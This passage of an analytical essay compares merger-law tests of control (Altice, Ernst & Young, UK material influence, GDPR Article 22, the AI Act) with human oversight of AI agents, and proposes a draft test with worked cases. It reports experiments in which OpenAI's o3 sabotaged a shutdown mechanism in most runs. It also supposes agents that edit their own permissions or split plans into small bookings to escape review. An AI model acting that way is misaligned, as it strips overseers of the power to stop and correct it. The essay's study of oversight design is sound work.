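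Altice also argued that the consent rights were too short-lived to count. The court answered that the change of control must last, but an act that contributes to it may be temporary. In *Altice Group Lux v Commission*, Advocate General Collins (2023) calculated that Altice had relied on these rights for four months and eleven days. The share purchase then continued the control that the agreement had begun. Collins also pointed to documents showing that Altice's advisers had warned it about gun jumping.

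Altice did win a smaller fine for failing to notify. The General Court had already cut that fine to €56.025 million, and the Court of Justice reduced it to €52.9125 million because the Commission had not explained why both breaches deserved the same amount. Failing to notify happens in an instant, whereas carrying out a deal too early continues until clearance. The two fines now total about €115.2 million, slightly less than the €115.5 million some summaries give.

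### Ernst & Young

The Court of Justice had limited the ban in an earlier case. KPMG Denmark, an accounting firm in KPMG's international network, had agreed to merge with Ernst & Young. It gave notice to leave the network before the Danish competition authority had cleared the merger. The authority considered this illegal and referred Ernst & Young to the state prosecutor for serious economic crime, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the EU Merger Regulation prohibition* (2018). Danish merger rules follow the EU's, so a Danish court asked the Court of Justice how far the ban extends.

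In May 2018, the European Court of Justice held that the standstill obligation for mergers covers only acts that "contribute to the change in control of the target undertaking", whether wholly or partly, in fact or in law. Wilson (2018) points out in *The ECJ provides welcome guidance on the stand-still obligation in mergers* that the Commission had argued for a much wider ban. KPMG Denmark's notice that it was leaving the KPMG network gave Ernst & Young no power over KPMG Denmark. Its departure may have affected the market, but Vucheva explains in *Gun-Jumping In Merger Control* that such effects are not enough to trigger the obligation.

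Altice later cited this ruling to argue that its consent rights fell outside the ban because they were not necessary for the transfer of the shares. The judges disagreed, because an act can contribute to a change of control without being necessary for it. They also repeated that the ban covers partial steps, since companies could otherwise complete a forbidden deal one piece at a time.

### Which changes to an agent should count

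The two cases suggest a way to sort changes to an agent into preparation and partial steps. Suppose the research leader plans to let her secretary send emails alone, once a colleague has reviewed the plan. In the meantime, she could have the secretary write practice replies that nobody sends. This is preparation, because it gives the secretary no new power. Letting it send real emails before the colleague has finished would be a partial step, like Altice's consent rights, and calling it a temporary trial would be no defence.

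The case for advance review is clearest when the research leader moves from approving each of the agent's actions to monitoring them, because she gives up her veto and keeps only the power to stop the agent.

Wider permissions should prompt a review when they give the agent a decision that a person used to make, such as what to tell journalists. Access to one more folder of published papers probably should not. Merger law likewise does not require a review when a controlling shareholder buys more shares without gaining new powers.

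Merger law fits less well when the same agent runs on a new model. Replacing a company's chief executive does not change who controls the company, because the shareholders keep their votes. The research leader also keeps her rights when the model changes. But her actual power depends on whether the model follows her instructions and whether she can spot its mistakes, and all her experience of both comes from the old model. Her position is closer to that of the parent company whose partner sold its stake to a competitor, because her rights are the same but she can no longer count on the behaviour she was used to.

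Hsu and colleagues list several changes besides a new model that would ordinarily void the assurance a bank has for an agent, including a move into a new field of use, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control and new routes by which agents can delegate work to one another. They want the system to distinguish these from changes that need only partial retesting and from changes that don't affect the assurance. Without such distinctions, a repair to a security flaw might have to wait as long for review as a decision to let an agent move money.

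The number of changes could still be a problem. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, a material change to such a platform would void the assurance for every agent that relies on it. They therefore ask platform operators to track which agents depend on which components, so that an update to one tool affects only the agents that use it.

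The Ernst & Young test also has a gap when applied to agents. Suppose the research leader dismisses the human assistant who handles her correspondence, shortly before the AI secretary takes over. Like KPMG Denmark's notice, the dismissal is a preparatory step that gives the secretary no new power. But it makes the leader more dependent on the secretary, so her right to refuse its work becomes harder to use. A review of agents should probably cover any step that removes the alternative to an agent, even though the court's test would exclude it.

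### Review in stages

OpenAI has introduced reviews similar to merger law's wait for clearance. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires one review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before release. These boundaries are easy to recognise, and each review takes place before more people start to rely on the model. The research leader could do something similar on a small scale by letting her secretary write first to her own group, then to other researchers and only later to journalists, with a review before each step.

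OpenAI sets this requirement for itself, whereas Altice faced an outside authority that could fine it. The stages also depend on who uses a model, so supervision could weaken while the model stays in the same stage. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so a review before staff use would have come too late to prevent it.

### When there is no signing date

The Commission could date Altice's breach from the day the company signed its agreement. A change in human control of an agent may have no such date. A user might turn off one kind of approval prompt in March and another in May, as many Claude Code users seem to do when they gain experience. A tired reviewer can lose control without changing any setting. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent can exceed its bounds "without any explicit institutional decision".

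Merger law can treat a series of share purchases as one acquisition because each purchase leaves a record. A reviewer's attention can decline without leaving a record, so an operator would need to test the reviewer at regular intervals, for instance with planted errors. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which an agent's assurance would lapse after a set number of days unless someone renewed it based on new evidence.

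The choice of baseline matters as much as the frequency of the tests. Suppose the research leader catches 80% of planted errors at first, her rate then falls by three percentage points a month, and a drop of more than ten points triggers a full review. If she compares each month with the one before, she never triggers a review, even though she catches only 44% after a year. If she compares each month with the original 80%, she triggers one in the fourth month, at 68%. If she tests herself only every three months, she finds out in the sixth month, at 62%. As long as the decline is steady:

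largest loss before a review = permitted drop + monthly decline × months between tests

With a permitted drop of ten points, this gives at most 13 points for monthly tests and 19 for quarterly ones. She also needs a fixed minimum. Otherwise, she could accept 68% as the new baseline at the first review and 56% at the next, losing more control each time.

Accurate tests take a lot of time. With 50 planted errors in each test, a fall in the reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 68% could easily be chance. With 200 it probably would not be, but at two minutes each she would spend nearly seven hours a month on planted errors alone. A large organisation could pool results from many reviewers, although the average might still be good when one of them has stopped reading.

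Periodic tests also detect a loss of control only after it has begun, so they can't replace review before a planned change. When a test shows that control has fallen too far, the operator should narrow what the agent may do until the review is complete, rather than just adding more approval gates.

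## How laws word a test of control: thresholds, lists and open standards

Lawmakers writing a test of human control must choose how to word the standard for passing it. They could set a number, list the evidence that counts, or require "effective" control and let judges decide what that means. Merger law has tried both numbers and open standards, and the UK has proposed a list. Several newer laws on data, AI and weapons already include tests of whether a person really decides, and their drafters faced the same choice.

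### A fixed line in the United States

Under US premerger rules, one company controls another if it holds at least 50% of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. A company controls a business without shares, such as a partnership, if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the business closes. Companies use these tests to determine which businesses belong to the buyer's group and which to the seller's. Whether they must notify regulators of the deal depends mainly on its value.

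A lawyer with a copy of the share register can usually apply this rule in an afternoon, but the results can be odd. If two shareholders have half of the votes each, both control the company. An investor with 40% does not control it under the rule, even if so few others attend meetings that the investor wins every vote.

The United States can tolerate these results because so little depends on the threshold. The Clayton Act, a competition statute from 1914, lets the authorities challenge any purchase of shares that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the buyer gains control. Under another rule, officials must ignore any device that companies adopt to avoid notifying and look at the substance of the deal. So a buyer who stops at 49.9% may avoid some paperwork, but the authorities can still challenge the purchase.

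### The open standard in the EU

The EU's definition of decisive influence sets no percentage threshold. Officials consider all the facts and the law together, so a buyer gains little by changing the formal structure of a deal. The Commission fined both Marine Harvest, which had only 48.5% of Morpol, and Altice, which did not yet own any shares in PT Portugal.

An open standard can leave buyers unsure whether they have control. Electrabel held its stake in CNR for more than three years before it asked the Commission whether it had control. The Commission's guidance helps by describing typical cases, such as a shareholder who can block a budget alone. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, and Altice gained nothing by relying on the part about deadlock.

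### Three levels in the UK, and a list that may never become law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that brings legal control of a company, de facto control of its policy, or material influence over its policy. Legal control typically requires more than half of the votes, but the two lower levels have no fixed percentage.

In January 2026 the UK government's *Refining our competition regime*, a consultation paper, proposed to make both of them more predictable. It accepted that people had long considered the flexibility of the UK's tests a strength. But businesses could find it hard to tell whether a deal was within the CMA's reach, especially if they were buying a minority stake or forming a partnership. They can send the CMA a short briefing note, but it will generally consider the note only after they have signed an agreement. The government therefore proposed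 that the CMA should be able to consider only these factors:

- shareholdings or voting rights above a threshold, for example 15%, or any shareholding or voting rights "in combination with other factors"
- rights to sit on the board or appoint directors
- special voting rights, or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

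This list is less closed than it looks. If the "other factors" in the first item can be anything, officials can consider whatever they like as long as the buyer has some shares. The last item would cover almost any contract between two companies, including Microsoft's supply of computing power to OpenAI. The list also limits which facts officials may consider but sets no threshold for when those facts amount to influence. An investor with 12% of the shares and a consultancy contract would know that both count, but not whether together they are enough.

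The CMA supported the list in its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, describing it as aligned with current practice and seeing no need for more factors. But a list that matches current practice may do little to change what businesses can expect, which the reform was meant to do. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright concluded in *Pushing ahead* that the change was unlikely to make much difference in practice, and UK Private Capital, an industry body, doubted that exhaustive criteria were the best way to reform the test.

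Some wanted a numerical threshold instead. Cleary Gottlieb's *Response to Consultation by Department for Business & Trade* (2026) argued that nobody should be treated as having material influence without at least 25% of the shares or votes. This threshold would be easy to apply, and it has some logic, because a shareholder with more than 25% can normally block the special resolutions that British companies need for their most fundamental changes. But a supplier without shares could then never be treated as having material influence over a company, however much the company depended on it.

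The competition lawyers Adams, Bonné and colleagues count only three in-depth merger inquiries based on material influence in 22 and a half years. None was borderline, because in each the buyer had either more than 15% of the shares and a seat on the board, or a stake of almost 30%. This suggests that the open test has seldom led to a surprising in-depth inquiry. A 25% threshold would have excluded at least one of the three. The count leaves out deals that the CMA cleared or settled at an earlier stage, and those that buyers dropped because they couldn't tell whether the test covered them. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Compete Overhaul* argues that a merger regime can discourage investors without blocking many deals.

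The proposal has stalled. In May 2026 the UK government announced a Competition Reform Bill in *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes*. The bill would clarify the tests for reviewing mergers, with the details left to the consultation. The prime minister then changed, and according to The Entrepreneurs Network the legislative programme went on hold. At the end of October the government was still analysing the consultation responses. For now, the CMA can still consider any factor it thinks relevant.

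### Certainty, evasion and cost

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the classic account of this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule takes more work to write than an open standard, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what it requires. An open standard is harder to use, because it leaves that work to everyone who later has to apply it, including the companies that need advice.

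Suppose a detailed rule takes 200 hours to write and one hour to apply, while an open standard takes 20 hours to write and ten to apply. The rule costs 180 more hours at the start and saves nine each time, so it is cheaper once people have used it more than 20 times. In general:

number of uses at which a rule pays off = extra hours to write it ÷ hours it saves per use

The British proposal partly follows this logic. Ministers can intervene in mergers that affect media plurality, financial stability or public health emergencies, and the UK government wanted to keep the open tests for these mergers. It said that the powers are important and that there have been few cases, 25 since 2002.

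For AI agents, the choice between precise rules and an open standard depends on who applies the test. An operator that has to classify thousands of actions a day needs precise rules, because no one can deliberate over each action. A court that has to decide who controlled an agent after a disaster can use an open standard, because it will see few such cases and they will vary a great deal.

People also adjust to how a test is worded. A fixed line lets them see exactly how close they can go, and they can work out from a closed list which kinds of influence won't count. The UK government planned to let ministers add factors later, but by then someone would already have used the gap. An open standard leaves fewer gaps but gives officials more room to stretch their powers. Cleary Gottlieb accuses the CMA of doing this in some deals with little connection to the UK.

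### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the person can normally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

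The word "solely" would be easy to get around if it were a fixed threshold. A bank could let software reject loan applications and pay someone to click "confirm" after each one. European data protection authorities anticipated this in 2018 guidance that, in effect, added an open standard. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

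In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit agency makes a decision about a person by scoring them, or whether only the lender that uses the score does. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. It gave her only general information about its method and argued that the lender made the decision.

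In December 2023 the judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, even though bank staff were in theory free to ignore it. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

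This is close to how merger officials look for the hidden buyer when another company signs the papers on its behalf. The court asked whose judgement determined the outcome, which the bank's signature did not establish. But it set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A lender that follows the score 99% of the time is surely covered. One that follows it 80% of the time and examines the rest closely might not be, and nobody can tell from the judgment how much reliance is enough. The 99% figure could also be misleading as evidence of reliance, since a lender whose staff examine every application might nearly always agree with a very good score.

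### The Uber and Ola rulings

Dutch courts examined the role of human reviewers in a case involving Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said that its staff investigated such cases and made the final decision. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement had been little more than a purely symbolic act.

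The appeal judges looked for evidence that a person could have changed the result and found very little. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. Nobody had talked to the drivers before deactivating their accounts, although an accusation of fraud would seem to call for it, and the messages sent to them were largely standard text. None of these facts would have been decisive alone. A well-qualified reviewer, for example, could reach a sound decision from the file without an interview. But taken together, they showed that Uber had no concrete evidence for its assertion that people had made the decisions. Goldman Sachs was in roughly the same position when it relied on Prysmian's declarations of independence.

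Judges in Amsterdam also applied Article 22 to Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose system made deductions from drivers' pay without any human involvement. That made the case easier, because the court did not have to decide how much human review is enough.

The rulings concern the drivers' rights to information and protection and don't set a general test of control. But they show that a court can tell real review from symbolic review without a numerical threshold, as long as it can demand records from the firm.

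### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the open standard in the statute itself. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act also lets ministers make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

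In June 2025 the UK Parliament passed an open standard for human involvement, with one compulsory factor and a power to add fixed rules later. In January 2026 the government moved in the opposite direction on company control, proposing to replace an open standard with a closed list.

There is a good reason to treat merger law and data law differently, because they give firms opposite incentives. In merger law, a finding of control brings duties, so a buyer wants to appear to have little influence. In data law, duties apply when human control is absent, so a firm wants to look as if its staff decide everything. Under the UK Act, for example, a firm that takes a significant decision must tell the person affected, let them respond and provide for human intervention, unless a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

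A closed list would therefore be more dangerous for agents than for mergers. A buyer has to give up something of value, such as its seat on the board, to stay off a list of influences. A firm that wants to appear to supervise an agent only has to add the items on the list. It can write a job description, run a training course and add a delay before each approval without anyone supervising the agent more closely.

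### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. It then lists what overseers must be able to do: understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

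Article 14 of the EU AI Act resembles the merger test, because it requires that a person be able to intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to the cartel test, because it depends on whether a person really took part in the decision. A system could satisfy Article 14 with an override button and still produce solely automated decisions because nobody considers using it.

Article 14 contains one fixed minimum. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. An official can easily check that two people verified a match, but the second verification adds very little if both people trust the system.

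These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues report that EU governments gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the fields the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products like lifts or medical devices.

Article 14 would probably not cover the research leader's AI secretary, even though one email from it could damage someone's career. The secretary is not a safety component and does not obviously fit any of the eight listed fields. A very similar agent that sorted job applications would be covered. Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem goes beyond the list of fields, because the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks then stay fairly stable and that everyone involved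 has a distinct role. An agent that acquires new tools or passes work to other agents weakens all three assumptions.

### The wording in the UN weapons talks

Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have kept to open wording. The draft text that the chair of the expert group circulated in May 2025 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners and many governments would prefer "meaningful human control". The United States has long favoured "judgment", and its military directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The choice of noun matters because a commander can exercise judgement when deciding to launch a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. The draft includes both nouns, and how much of each is necessary depends on the context.

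An open standard works in merger law because the Commission and the courts have applied it to real deals for decades, and their decisions show what it means in practice. The weapons text has no court to interpret it, so each government would decide what "context-appropriate" means for its own weapons, at least at first, and much of the evidence would be secret.

The group has been more specific about how to limit a weapon. In a 2023 report adopted by consensus, it called on states, where necessary, to limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits resemble the spending caps and credentials that restrict an AI agent. An inspector could check some of them without knowing what anyone was thinking, and governments found them easier to accept than a definition of control. The experts have not yet finished a text, so the wording may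 well change again.

### A draft test for agents

Experience with these laws suggests that a test of human control over AI agents should combine an open standard, a non-exhaustive list of indicators and a few fixed minimums. The draft below is a proposal for debate, and no legislature or standards body has adopted it.

The standard borrows from the EU's definition of control. A person or organisation controls an agent if, considering both its formal powers and how the arrangement works in practice, it has an effective possibility of determining or blocking the decisions that set the agent's course. A judge would weigh these indicators and any others that seemed relevant:

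| Indicator | Suggests control | Suggests no control |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions held | The overseer settles the permissions and a specific plan | The overseer approves a general aim |
| Timing | A refusal takes effect before the action does | The overseer learns of the action afterwards |
| Record of review | The overseer catches most planted errors | The overseer approves everything within seconds |
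| Information | The overseer has a log that the agent can't alter | The overseer relies on the agent's summaries |
| Alternatives | The work can continue if the overseer refuses | Refusal would halt work that nobody else can do |
| Other parties | Instructions reach any subagents unchanged | Other people or agents can change them |

Whatever the indicators suggest, an overseer who fails any of three fixed minimums does not control the agent:

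1. A named person on the overseer's side can stop all of the agent's work, including that of its subagents, and has tested this in the past 90 days and since the last change of model.
2. The agent can't change its own permissions, monitoring or logs.
3. Before an irreversible action above a limit set in advance, the agent has to wait for a person's approval.

The minimums cover things that are easy to check and hard to fake. Attention is neither, so the draft leaves it to the indicators and doesn't require a particular effective veto rate (the share of harmful actions a reviewer stops). Meeting the minimums isn't enough to establish control. An operator could technically meet the third minimum with a limit of €1 billion, but a judge would then find that the approver decides nothing important. The US anti-avoidance rule backs up the 50% threshold in the same way.

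The 90-day limit is arbitrary in a way that a threshold of half the votes is not, because no relevant change in a stop button occurs at 90 days. To defend the figure, a regulator would need evidence of how often stop mechanisms fail. The overseer, who has the records, would bear the burden of proof, as Uber effectively did.

The draft is a design standard. An operator that fails it should restrict the agent or switch it off until the operator can pass, and remains liable for any harm.

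### A coding agent that needs no approval

A freelance programmer has set her coding agent to approve all of its own requests. It runs on her laptop and can use all her passwords, including one for a client's live database. She writes a careful plan every morning, and she knows from last week's test that she can stop the agent by closing a window.

She fails the test, so a judge needn't look at the indicators. The agent can use her passwords to edit the file that contains its own permissions, so she fails the second minimum. It can also delete the client's database without waiting for her, so she fails the third. Her morning plan doesn't change the result, because nothing makes the agent follow it.

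She could pass without approving any commands if she ran the agent in an isolated copy of the project, without the database password, and transferred its changes to the real project herself. Automatic approval inside the copy would matter much less, because nothing would take effect outside it until she accepted the changes. Timing and the record of review would become the decisive indicators. She is in control if she reads the changes and catches most planted errors, but probably not if she accepts every batch within seconds.

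Reasonable judges could disagree about whether a programmer who meets the minimums but seldom reads anything has control. One might follow the Marine Harvest ruling and find that she does, because she can turn the approval prompts back on at any time. Another might reply that a shareholder receives notice of a meeting and can decide to attend, but the programmer gets no notice that the next batch contains something important, so she doesn't know when to start reading. The second argument seems stronger for a design standard.

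### A purchasing agent with a budget

A hotel group uses an agent to place about 400 supply orders a month. The agent needs the purchasing manager's approval to spend more than €500 on one order or €60,000 in a month. Each month she approves a plan that names the suppliers, the products and a price range for each. Her assistant checks 20 randomly chosen orders the day after the agent places them, when the hotels can still cancel most of them. The agent can't alter its limits or its log, and the manager tests the stop button every month.

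The arrangement meets the minimums, and the manager probably controls the agent. The plan is the deciding factor, because it is specific enough for the manager to refuse and covers the decisions a purchasing department exists to make. The cap and the checks support it, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. If four of the month's 400 orders are bad, the sample has only about a 19% chance of including any of them, but no single order can cost more than €500. If 20 orders are bad, the chance rises to about 65%, so a widespread fault will probably be found within a month or two. These figures assume that the assistant recognises a bad order on sight.

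The result depends on details that a closed list would miss. If the plan only told the agent to keep the hotels well stocked at reasonable prices, it would be a general declaration, and most judges would probably find against the manager despite the cap.

Judges might disagree about a manager who approves a specific plan that the agent drafted. If she changes a few lines each month, she seems to be deciding. If she has never changed a line, the agent may have learned what she wants, or she may no longer know the market well enough to object. One judge might accept the plan as her decision because she had the power to refuse it. Another might want to see whether she noticed a planted error, such as a supplier charging twice the usual price. The test allows either approach, which is a drawback of using an open standard.

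### A group of agents that only the provider can halt

A haulage firm rents 40 agents from a software provider to plan routes, book drivers and negotiate with warehouses. The agents share a message board and pass work to one another. The firm's dispatcher sets their goals and approves any booking above €5,000. She can send them instructions but can't stop them. The provider can halt all 40 within a minute, and tests that ability every month. It has promised not to read the firm's messages, so it doesn't know what the agents are doing.

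The firm fails the first minimum because nobody on its side can stop the agents. Some judges would find this harsh, because the dispatcher holds more of the important decisions than anyone else, and in merger law a shareholder who sets the budget doesn't lose control because someone else has the keys to the factory. A defender of the minimum would answer that managers keep to a budget and stop work when told, while 40 agents giving one another orders may not. The dispatcher might also see each booking and still miss a plan that the agents had spread over many small bookings.

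Passing the first minimum doesn't put the provider in control. It can switch the agents off and choose their model, but it doesn't approve their plans or see their work. On most of the indicators, it resembles a regulator that can ground an airline. Most judges would probably conclude that nobody controls these agents, though one who gave great weight to the choice of model might disagree.

The two companies could change that with a contract. The provider could agree to halt the agents within two minutes of any request from the dispatcher, without asking for reasons, and the two companies could practise this every month. Under the EU's definition, control can rest on a contract, and by the same reasoning the firm would then have an effective power to stop the agents. It would still need a way to see what the agents were telling one another, such as a log of the message board that the agents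 can't edit. If the provider kept a right to refuse the request, judges would have to decide whether being able to ask for a halt is the same as being able to order one. It is safer to say that it isn't, because the dispatcher would find out whether the provider agreed with her only when she needed the agents to stop.

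## Where the comparison with companies fails

### The cost of a wrong answer

After the European Commission finds that a buyer controls a company, its main task is still to decide whether the deal would harm competition, and it may well clear the deal. If officials wrongly find control, the buyer has to prepare a filing and wait for a clearance it never needed. By contrast, a finding that a person controls an AI agent usually ends the discussion. The agent starts work, and other people drop precautions they would otherwise have taken. For example, a university might let the research leader's AI secretary handle exam results because it believes the research leader reviews every email.

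Two recent papers give other names to the false assurance that Manheim and Homewood call a veneer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare loose use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it makes AI systems look safer than they are. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the problem "fictional human oversight" and argues that explicit tests of what reviewers can do should replace claims that a human is in the loop.

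The difference in costs should change how much evidence a test requires. Suppose an official thinks that someone has control with probability *p*. A finding of control would be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a denial would be wrong with probability *p*. Finding control therefore has the lower expected cost only when:

*p* > cost of wrongly finding control ÷ (cost of wrongly finding it + cost of wrongly denying it)

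In a hypothetical merger case, an unnecessary filing costs €1 million, while missing a change of control costs customers €4 million. To minimize expected losses, officials should find control whenever its probability exceeds 20%. For an AI agent, wrongly finding that a human controls it might lead to €9 million of harm, while wrongly denying it costs €1 million in delay, so the threshold is 90%. Evidence that makes control 60% likely would therefore justify a finding of control in the merger case but fall far short for the agent.

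No authority calculates its standard of proof this way, and the gap is probably smaller in practice. Because of a mistaken finding, a buyer can be fined or lose a deal that could not be delayed. But the buyer knows about the finding and can appeal, while people harmed by a badly supervised agent may never learn that anyone vouched for it.

But a regulator may need a finding of control only to decide who must keep an agent's logs, not to let the agent start work. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship, draws on earlier work by Davidovic to argue that the requirements of meaningful control depend on its purpose. Mitchell and colleagues trace the human in the loop to fields that gave this person different jobs: preventing unintended harm in aviation, authorising consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and providing feedback for training in machine learning. Someone who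 labels training data well may not be able to prevent a crash.

The merger standard can therefore still be used where a finding of control only imposes duties. Evidence that makes control 60% likely could be enough to require the research leader to keep logs, but not enough to let her secretary handle exam results.

A strict standard will sometimes prevent organisations from deploying useful agents. Baum and colleagues accept this for high-risk agents. If nobody can yet meet the oversight requirements, they want organisations to defer deployment rather than relax the requirements. The formula requires a lower probability for agents that can do little damage. For example, if a mistaken approval and a mistaken refusal would each cost €10,000, any probability above 50% is enough.

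### Enforcement by courts and by machines

When a company's shareholders vote to dismiss a director, the vote is effective because so many other people act on it. Even if the director refuses to go, the company registers the change, its bank stops accepting the director's signature, and its staff take orders from somebody else. If necessary, a court orders the director out.

The research leader relies on her AI secretary alone to follow her instruction never to share unpublished results. Whether it does depends largely on how the developer trained the model. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare this training to teaching a puppy not to urinate indoors. The developer rewards good outputs, penalises bad ones and hopes the model draws the intended lesson. The puppy may learn not to urinate in the living room but still do so in the bedroom. The research leader could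 explain the rule to her secretary, but Baum and colleagues point out that a conversation with an agent may not change its underlying dispositions.

A permission check can nevertheless enforce some limits more strictly than any contract, because it can make the forbidden act fail. A contract cannot prevent its own breach, and often gives the injured party only a claim for compensation. Altice made this argument about its own consent rights.

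Arbel and colleagues describe agents that carry digital tokens granting them limited authority. One copy of a model might inspect network settings but not change them, while another could authorise purchases of up to $100. A bank would check the token against a public registry in a fraction of a second and refuse any payment it didn't cover. Suppliers often have to guess what a human employee is authorised to do, but they could look up an agent's authority. Some of this technology is already on sale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Nvidia launched a platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave.

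These controls determine what an agent can access, including money, files and tools, and for how long, but not how well it uses them. If the secretary may read unpublished manuscripts and email outside researchers, a permission check will let it email them a manuscript, whether or not that is wise.

The problem is harder when each step is defensible. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, the secretary forwards a manuscript to several people, each time for a good reason, until confidential work has spread much further than the research leader would allow. In another, it declines meetings for sensible reasons but mostly turns away students, whose requests for supervision tend to arrive at short notice. The research leader could write a limit to prevent either pattern, but only after she had foreseen or noticed it.

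Blycha and colleagues also point out that technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. A junior employee could give an agent the firm's payment credentials without any right to do so, and every payment would still pass the technical checks. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person, and checking its acts against a machine-readable legal instrument as it runs. This would help establish who is responsible, but rules that call for judgement would remain hard to check, because another fallible AI model might have to interpret them.

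The objection about enforcement therefore holds for matters of judgement, but not for limits that a machine can check by counting or matching. A company can leave much of its policy in words because its staff usually understand it and other institutions help enforce it. An operator should turn as many of its strategic decisions as possible into permissions, and shouldn't assume that an agent will follow the rest.

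### Which agent did it?

Officials rarely have trouble identifying the company that a buyer might control, because it has a name, a registration number and assets, and it remains the same company even if all its staff change. An AI agent may have nothing comparable.

Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet in 2030. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another developer's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to examine nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the open-source agents no longer exist. According to the records, the decisive approval came from a version of the original agent that nobody claims.

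The law could need two kinds of identity here, which Arbel and colleagues call thin and thick. Thin identity links each action to a responsible human. Thick identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty.

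Thick identity is hard to establish. A swarm of copies may act as one agent or as many, and models from different developers can work together. An agent can change piece by piece until little of the original remains, or exist only for one small task. When someone copies an agent, it is unclear which copy continues the original. Researchers can barely read a model's goals from its internal workings, so they have to infer them from behaviour, which can be misleading.

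Thin identity is usually enough for a test of human control, because the test concerns a person's power over whatever acts on that person's behalf, however many agents that is. An operator can treat everything that runs on its credentials as one unit.

Shutdown is an exception, because an agent's behaviour may depend on what it treats as itself. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Arbel and colleagues cite, o3, an older OpenAI model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", shut down. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. An operator who tests the stop button on one copy among thousands may therefore learn little about how the last copy would behave.

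### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to supply the missing identity by having agents act through companies. Humans named in a public record would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owner would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could issue tokens with narrower authority to other agents. Anything an agent did with the key or a token would count as the A-corp's own act, so a victim could sue the A-corp without working out which copy of an agent did the damage.

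They expect thick identity to emerge by itself. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an AI manager has a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. If it chooses badly, those agents will waste the A-corp's resources, and A-corps that do this often will run out of money. The survivors should behave like coherent agents that respond to penalties. Nobody has tested this prediction on real A-corps. Even if it is right, competition removes a badly run A-corp only after it fails, and the failure may hurt other people first.

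Liability is another difficulty. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than their stake. If an A-corp with €10,000 causes €1 million of damage, its victims may have to bear the other €990,000. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that company law already struggles with the moral hazard of limited liability, and that similar protection for AI would make it worse. It adds that agents can take part in commerce without legal personality, because they already conclude trades for humans.

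Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could still hold owners personally liable for giving an A-corp too little capital or using it to hide fraud. They add that limited liability would encourage people to register their agents, although Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that do business. They are willing to drop limited liability if it works badly. Compulsory insurance might answer more of the objection, since it would pay victims even when an owner had done nothing wrong.

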